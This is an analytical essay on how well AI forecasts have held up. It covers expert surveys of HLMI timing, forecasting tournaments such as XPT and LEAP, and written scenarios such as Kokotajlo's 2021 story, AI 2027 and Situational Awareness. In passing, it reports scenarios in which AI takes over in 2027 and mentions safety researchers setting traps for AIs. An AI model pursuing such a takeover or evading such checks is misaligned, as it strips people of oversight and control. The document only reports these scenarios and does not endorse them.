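The median forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 in the summer 2022 survey to 2047 in the October 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues held similar views to those from the old ones. Wording doesn't explain the change either, because both surveys used the same mixture of questions. Even the version of the question that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait for HLMI than the combined figure from 2022.

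Respondents' views changed less between 2022 and 2023 than the 13-year fall suggests. In 2022 they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, compared with the 50% that respondents gave for that year in 2023. An increase of 17 percentage points is a reasonable reaction to a surprising year, but it moves the median a long way because the probability rises slowly from one year to the next.

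After the same news, respondents moved their dates for narrow tasks by only one year on average, but moved their date for the automation of all occupations by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. In both long-range questions, the remaining wait shrank by a little over a third. This suggests that respondents had a rough sense that AI was "far away" and shortened the wait in proportion, rather than working out a new date. If equally surprising news had the same effect again, a wait of 24 years would become about 15.

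The published confidence interval does not cover this kind of uncertainty. It was narrower in 2023 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents' predictions had not converged. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what researchers think on average, but it cannot correct an error that most of them share. The choice of question alone moved the 2023 survey's date by 17 years, so quoting 2047 without a wide range makes the survey look far more precise than it is.

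Views about what happens after HLMI have changed less. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was roughly an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. This stability is weak support for any takeoff model, because no event had yet tested these answers, whereas ChatGPT had given respondents a reason to reconsider when HLMI would arrive.

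Armstrong and Sotala's argument from psychology helps explain why the narrow forecasts did better. People develop good judgement when they make similar predictions repeatedly and soon learn the results. AI researchers see benchmarks improve every few months but have never seen HLMI arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise treats the lack of a track record on AGI as the most important weakness of expert surveys.

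Levermore thought his results should make sceptics slightly more willing to trust the experts' long-range dates, but the case for this is weak. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the next year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. If both groups forecast benchmarks equally well, we can't use their accuracy on benchmarks to decide which group to believe about HLMI.

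## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments include some questions that resolve within a few years, and they usually reward accuracy. Organisers can then compare researchers with "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, and compare both with a simple trend line. By contrast, most people who answer a survey about 2047 will never find out how accurate they were, and they aren't paid for accuracy.

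### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH contains problems from contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level. The other two test whether a model can recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

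| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters started. Google's Minerva model raised it to 50.3% on the day the question closed. Had Minerva come out a day later, the crowd's forecast for that date would have looked much better, but its forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been too low.

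The forecasting conditions were partly to blame. The prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that scores on MATH would pass 50% by 2026.

Extrapolating from past scores would not have helped either, because MATH was only months old. Its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. The pace of progress on other new benchmarks would have been a better guide. One reader pointed to LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

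Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the crowd did. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, and they were much more accurate. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, in which he identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgot that newer models would train on more data.

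### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They discussed their forecasts in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI:

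| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, this would be 65 to 1 evidence in favour of the experts. But the outcomes are closely related, and if one mistake explains all four misses, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. The experts did poorly too, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 25%. A year after the first gold-medal scores, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

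Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in climate technology as well as in AI, which made their climate forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field.

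Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, whereas a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH. The result is therefore weak evidence that extending the trend would beat forecasters on AI questions alone.

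### Thirty-five million dollars

The tournament's worst AI forecasts may have been those of how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' figure was already too low in 2023. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Most expensive AI training run by year* resolved at $178 million for the first year it covers.

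Their forecasts for 2030 failed even further ahead of the deadline. Ajeya Cotra pointed out in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that both groups expected the largest training run to cost about $100 million to $180 million by then. GPT-4.5 had exceeded that by February 2025, at about $400 million. Cotra guessed that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, which looks too high but was closer.

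Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes the teams' reasons. One team thought the cost of training had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for years. Another noticed that GPT-3 had cost far less than OpenAI's 2018 trend in computing implied. They were right that the old trend had ended, but the superforecasters' range implied that spending would rise by only 6% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050. At 11%, spending takes nearly seven years to double, compared with less than nine months at the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has estimated.

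Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts less accurate. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who checked the full report found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the others. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by a smaller amount.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's biological anchors model, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their forecasts of slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of computing together caused most of the delay, with spending having the larger effect. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years, though they were forecasting image recognition and she was forecasting transformative AI.

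These inputs explain only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. With their figures, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. But when asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of a year of economic growth above 15% by then. They evidently doubted that enough computing power would produce such AI, or that such AI would make the economy grow that fast.

Their long-range answers were also not entirely coherent, because an event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070. The median superforecaster gave such growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100. Experts made the same mistake on a larger scale, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

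### Accuracy and views on risk

Correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore did not show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If worried and unworried people expect roughly the same next few years, results from those years cannot show which group is right. Four months of discussion did not change either side's views much.

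Some questions that resolve in 2030 may show more clearly which group forecasts better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year for AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Where two starting values appear, the second includes o3, a model OpenAI announced while people were still submitting forecasts.

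| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
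| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Forecasters anticipated nearly all of the improvement on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, three quarters of it on OSWorld and a little over half on Cybench. They overestimated the improvement only on SWE-bench. Those who gave 80% ranges for the five benchmarks were also well calibrated, since on average 81% of the ranges contained the result, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

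Part of the revenue error came from the form, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion, not the $4.7 billion given on the form. Applying the forecasters' implied 3.4-fold growth to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

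Forecasters also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, an increase they had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that models would give much help to people without specialist training. The answers to these questions depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models can do.

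The respondents were far from representative of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X posts. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They overestimated public concern but underestimated how much customers would pay, although one would expect such a group to overestimate AI.

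### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, a three-year panel that collects forecasts every month. *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The rest were economists, people from industry and think tank staff, so "expert" covers a much wider group in LEAP than in AI Impacts' surveys.

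Several of their forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

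This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on a test of only 15 problems, so a model's score could easily be twenty points away from its true ability. GPT-5.2 solved five problems. According to a reader's comment, the four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. The forecast was still too low, and because the question was about the best score by any model, forecasters should have allowed for a lucky one.

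In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR's November result probably corresponds to an 80% time horizon of five to seven hours, though on a new set of tasks.

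The experts' figure is almost exactly what METR's original trend gives, since a horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours at the end of December. But horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, which gives 6.4 hours. The panel may have reached its figure some other way, but it would have been more accurate if it had used the recent trend.

The panel's forecasts for mathematics were also too slow. In summer 2025 it estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the estimates as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came about 14 months after the survey. Assuming the same chance every year, the 2030 estimate implies a chance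 of about 5% over those 14 months.

Human mathematicians had solved one of the problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. Extending that rate gives about a 19% chance of another solution by 2030, so the experts' 20% forecast assumed little speedup from AI. One success cannot show that 20% was a bad forecast, but the experts also underestimated progress on the FrontierMath benchmark. AIgazine also reports that just 23% of them expected AI to solve it by 2030, and GPT-6 Astra very nearly did so this September.

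The panel expects AGI much later. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. AGI here means AI that beats a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the non-physical work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach this agreement before 2100 moves the median date to about 2057.

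Another question was when AI would forecast better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary of the answers made superforecasters sound more bullish than its full report did. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap probably closed in July.

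### The scenario question

The panel's most disputed result came from a question about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

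Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects every panellist to vote for it if it happens and one in seven to vote for it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 23%, more than twice the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and changed its wording, as *Introducing LEAP* now notes.

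They also objected that the slow scenario was not slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. An author of the report replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower. That is true, but the options listed can influence what people think is normal, as AI Impacts found when it asked about fixed numbers of years. Reality may also match different scenarios in different fields. For example, the slow scenario has AI rarely solving difficult problems in new ways, which is already out of date in mathematics, but its household robots are still a forecast.

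### One year and three years

The panel's experts followed the trend for the first few months of their forecasts and then abandoned it. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but did not expect eight hours until 2030. Those forecasts imply that the doubling time will lengthen from about seven months to between two and three years. If the time horizon instead kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos preview's figure, it would reach eight hours by about February 2027.

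Anchoring on the latest number explains some of this. The teams in the 2022 tournament that forecast training costs as a modest multiple of current costs are a clear example. FrontierMath is close to an experiment, because o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% partway through the AI Digest survey. The median of the forecasts made before that was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The nearly perfect overall median of 40% therefore combined errors in opposite directions. Staying close to the current number may cause little error over one year, but the error compounds if growth continues.

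Unfamiliarity with how AI improves with scale is a less complete explanation. Domain experts beat superforecasters on all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, but Steinhardt knew the field well and was still more pessimistic about MATH than Hypermind's generalists. His forecasts improved after a year of seeing results and making predictions. The experts' low forecasts of training costs are weaker evidence against this explanation, because about a third of those who answered worked on other subjects, such as biosecurity.

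The choice of questions also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark when models are bad at it, and companies then work on the ones that attract attention. Forecasts about a wider range of AI events have not shown the same bias. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. A forecaster quoted in *Personal forecasting retrospective* thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to strongly outweigh that result. Steinhardt's crowd also expected too much progress on altered images.

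Timing probably matters as much as any of these. Hypermind's forecasters answered before Minerva was released and did not foresee the effect it would have within a year. The 2022 tournament ended two years before reasoning models, which did much to raise mathematics scores. Most of the year that AI Digest's respondents were forecasting came after o3 had shown what reasoning models could do. If such jumps happen at random about once every two years, the chance of no jump is 61% over one year and 22% over three. A forecaster who always extrapolates from the smooth part of the trend will therefore usually look accurate after one year and too cautious after three.

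## Year-by-year written scenarios

A tournament forecaster predicts one number for one date, while a scenario writer has to make many numbers fit together and decide who pays for the training runs, what people do with the models and how governments react. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) explains that he wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He published the scenario more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method for *AI 2027*, and they scrapped the draft and started again many times.

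### An improbable story as a yardstick

A detailed story almost never comes true in full, because the chances of its parts multiply. Suppose a story contains 35 unrelated statements, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all of them come true is about 1 in 2,500, but the writer should expect about 28 to. A few wrong details are therefore no evidence against the writer. The number of correct statements is more informative, and so is whether events happen earlier or later than in the story.

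Writing a full story can also raise questions that nobody has asked. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had not wondered how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings until he reached that part of the story.

But the method leaves out surprises, because the most likely next year rarely contains one. A scenario written this way will show progress that is too fast if most surprises are delays, and too slow if most are breakthroughs. Its dates can also differ from the writer's median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

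### The 2021 story

| Year | Came true | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots that intellectuals find shallow; the first software libraries for chaining prompts appear | Giant models trained on images as well as text are standard (mostly later) |
| 2023 | Intense hype; training costs above $100 million; revenue covers them within about a year | The largest training runs take a whole year |
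| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP; the US and China fight over chips (from 2022) | Hype fades; new factories ease the chip shortage; AI propaganda spreads widely; Kamala Harris wins the election |
| 2025 | Developers focus on letting models run longer before they answer; safety researchers set traps for AIs and get confusing results | AI first matches experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy (a program largely did so in 2022) |
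| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work; world economic growth has not sped up | Chatbots commonly play video games with their users; the internet splits into four zones of censorship and propaganda |

Several people have graded parts of this record. A LessWrong user called Jonny scored the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
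|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post incorrectly adds the last two totals as 8 and 6.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 50% and then 44%. Jonny spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo a few weeks later. Jonny also rated each prediction's difficulty, and rated every clearly wrong one as at least somewhat speculative.

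Jonny thought the technical predictions had done better than the social ones. Kokotajlo agrees that he "basically missed" on propaganda, though he is unsure how much of it exists, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He had also assumed that technology companies would keep taking sides in American politics. Jonny found that seven new chip factories had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

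The technical predictions that were wrong were often too cautious. Kokotajlo based his cost estimates on Cotra's but assumed costs would fall about 50% faster. He expected better methods to cut the compute needed for a giant model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the price of compute to fall tenfold too. At the rates Epoch AI measured, five years of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 240, and prices fall by a factor of 4 to 10. So his price estimate was reasonable, but his estimate of algorithmic progress was more than 20 times too low. The story also barely mentions programming, which became one of the main uses of AI agents.

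Kokotajlo later explained that he stopped at 2026 because AI takes over in 2027 in his unfinished draft, and he found that part confusing to write. He noted that many readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away found the published part reasonable. The story's success is therefore good evidence that he understood where language models were heading, but weak evidence for a takeover in 2027.

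### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The individual results varied a lot:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
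| 80% time horizon | The underlying model's curve | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rises during 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the forecasters had originally placed the start |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

Using the faulty graph the forecasters published, instead of a curve from their model, lowers the time-horizon result from 1.04 to 0.66. It is also unclear how to convert a test score into a pace of progress. The best SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13. Another possible measure is the time taken to reach 85%, but no model had reached that score by the end of the year.

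Measured progress in how much AI speeds up research depends on which starting estimate is used. Suppose forecasters think AI is speeding up research by 20% and predict 50% a year later, then learn that the true figures were 0% at the start and 20% at the end. They would find no progress from their original estimate, but two thirds of the predicted gain from the corrected one. AI Futures Project had similarly lowered its estimate for early 2025, which made progress on this measure look especially slow.

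The forecasters then combined the results. Averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally, which gives compute more weight, produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred the lower figures because they were more uncertain about what a given amount of compute can achieve than about how much compute companies would have.

An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had been more favorable. It concluded in the autumn that events were only about a month late, since the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But August was four months after the scenario came out, so a month's delay means events were moving at about 80% of the predicted pace. The SWE-bench score was also still several points below the forecast.

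In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to 70–90%, but they had also changed which predictions they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, split research speed into separate estimates for public and internal models, and left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company because they had too little data. It is therefore hard to know how much of the increase came from faster progress and how much from the changes to the predictions. Grading the same predictions at both dates would have made this clearer.

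Their largest error was in public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. Kokotajlo thought people were paying more attention than the survey suggested. A reader replied that this impression came disproportionately from people who were already interested in AI. Kokotajlo accepted that public attention is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, and that leaving it out would have raised the estimated pace.

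The scenario's chapter on mid-2026 predicted China's actions poorly. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of either. They thought its prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind was about right. They doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were as secure as the scenario's leading company.

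Two results from the autumn are ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September, when the scenario's largest company was earning $38 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's speed-up of progress at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Research speed had been behind the scenario in February.

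In the scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The November estimate of 1.7 is not directly comparable because it covers all AI progress, and an estimate for software alone would be higher.

### Stretching the rest of the story

AI Futures Project redates the later events in *AI 2027* by dividing the time from publication to each event by the measured pace. In the scenario, takeoff runs through 2027, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The table counts from April 2025 and puts the start of takeoff in January 2027.

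| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Start of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Overall figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Middle estimate, August | August 2027 | About December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the range, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

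The choice of average moves the start of takeoff by up to 13 months and superintelligence by 20. In February, the forecasters also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. When they used their later model to account for this, the dates for a 65% pace moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment matters about as much as the choice of average, and it comes from the kind of model that the scenario was supposed to check.

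The rule works if one steady cause, such as slow growth in computing power, delays every stage by the same proportion. It exaggerates later delays if the writers merely overestimated where AI was at the start. The delay so far is

delay = months since publication × (1 − pace)

At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, a 65% pace meant a delay of about three months, and by August 2026 a 75% pace meant a delay of four months. If the delay has nearly stopped growing, takeoff would start around May 2027, three months earlier than the stretching rule gives, and the measured pace would keep rising towards 100% even if AI never moved faster than in the story. But the two gradings used different lists, so they are weak evidence for this pattern.

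If AI is speeding up its own development, the average pace since 2025 also understates the current pace. The average was 65% of the scenario's pace after nine months and 75% after 16, so the last seven months covered about six months of the scenario, a pace of 88%. If the rest of the scenario unfolds at that rate, takeoff would start in June 2027.

The rule is ambiguous when measures disagree. Being five months ahead of the story in November 2026 would put reality at the story's April 2027, when the leading company already has superhuman coders. Nobody has reported such a system in reality. Either the estimate of research speed is too high, or AI can speed up research this much before it fully automates coding. In the second case, the story has events in the wrong order, which no single multiplier can correct.

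Kokotajlo gave the rule little weight in August. At a 75% pace, it put an Automated Coder in mid-2027, while his other methods pointed to 2028. He called this an "interesting convergence" but moved his forecast only one month earlier.

Early success also may not carry over to later stages. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects, much as Erdil might, that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which does not show whether automated researchers could quickly master everything else. This objection applies to any version of the stretching rule, because a scenario can be accurate up to the automation of AI research and wrong about what follows. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably caused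 some of Anthropic's acceleration.

### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It is an argument with dates rather than a year-by-year story, but like *AI 2027* it covers computing power, automated research and competition with China.

The forecast of compute growth in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay has held up well. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year. Together they give tenfold annual growth in effective compute, close to the 10.7- to 12-fold growth in Epoch AI's figures. In an audit a year after the essay, Nathan Delisle found the pace roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude, or six months of growth, above or below the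 trend. Aschenbrenner had an easier task than Cotra because researchers had published much better measurements by 2024. We also cannot infer from the growth rate how much effective compute AGI needs.

Investment in data centres has grown even faster than he expected. His revenue forecast looked worse at first. He expected AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but in March the most generous count was about $60 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. That makes the forecast correct if it refers to combined revenue, but not if a single company had to earn that much.

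The geopolitical claims have held up less well. Aschenbrenner expected openly available models to fall behind and American companies' secrets to become a lasting advantage. By mid-2026, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones, at a fraction of the price. One public scorecard therefore marked this claim wrong. Of the essay's seven other main claims, it rated three as on track, including the growth in effective compute, and four as open or too early to judge.

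Critics of that verdict point out that the best models are still closed, and that investors are paying enormous sums for them. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, so their success doesn't necessarily mean they could lead. But if competitors can copy most of a model's abilities within months, keeping its weights secret gives only a temporary advantage. Aschenbrenner's case for treating AI companies' secrets as a national security priority depends on how long that advantage lasts.

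The arms race Aschenbrenner expected has also been slow to appear. Chinese models have become much more competitive since 2024, but China's investment in AI seems small compared with America's, and its government has discouraged companies from importing some Nvidia chips. It is too early to judge his forecast of a US government AGI project in 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake about China, probably because it also assumed that governments would react to AI's progress sooner than they have.

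The scorecards also have weaknesses. Claude did most of the analysis for a March 2026 evaluation, and the section on China was added only after a reader complained that it was missing. Revenue is rated the clearest miss in that evaluation, and open models in the later scorecard. When a scorecard covers only a few broad claims, the choice of claims can affect the result as much as the evidence does.

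### Graders and famous survivors

AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of its predictions and reported that progress was behind the scenario's schedule, which makes its self-grading more credible than most. In February it also chose a lower average than it could have. But it still decided which parts of the scenario to count and which to drop. It acknowledges that some of its qualitative successes were easy. For example, the scenario described companies writing rules for their models' behaviour, which they were already doing when it came out.

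Outside graders have to decide how closely events must match a scenario. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* listed 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or impossible to test. Leaving out those 22 would raise the share to 87%.

In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to the original timelines work, found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events. The strongest is that Anthropic's Mythos model became very good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, much as the scenario's models do. Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that was a conflict between a government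 and a company, not between a company and its employees. OpenAI's relations with the Pentagon were closer to the story, and parallels are easier to find when the fictional company can be matched to any of several real ones.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's 2021 story "got it all right", then listed several misses. *AI 2027* also cites the story as evidence of its team's forecasting record. Around a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. Far fewer people would have heard of the 2021 story if its predictions had failed.

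To see how much this selection could matter, suppose 100 people each make 35 unrelated predictions, each with a 40% chance of coming true. A typical person gets 14 right, but the best of the hundred gets about 21 right by luck, more than Kokotajlo's 19. With only ten people, the best score would be about 18 or 19. The number of comparable stories is unknown but probably small. Kokotajlo challenged critics in 2021 to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from that year. Without such stories, there is no good baseline for judging his record, though his correct predictions about training compute and longer reasoning were too specific to dismiss as luck.

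Less famous scenarios add a little evidence. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews a timeline that its author had published to hold himself accountable. He gave himself "probably D" for predicting that an AI-written post would get at least 30 upvotes on LessWrong in 2022. Kokotajlo had predicted that one would get more than 100 points by 2025, but neither he nor Collier could remember that happening.

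When Collier asked how much the 2021 record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that for the first story he had to anticipate how text predictors would become chatbots, then systems that reason at length, then agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more such changes, including large teams of AIs, new architectures and an intelligence explosion. He thinks that probably makes it harder to get right.
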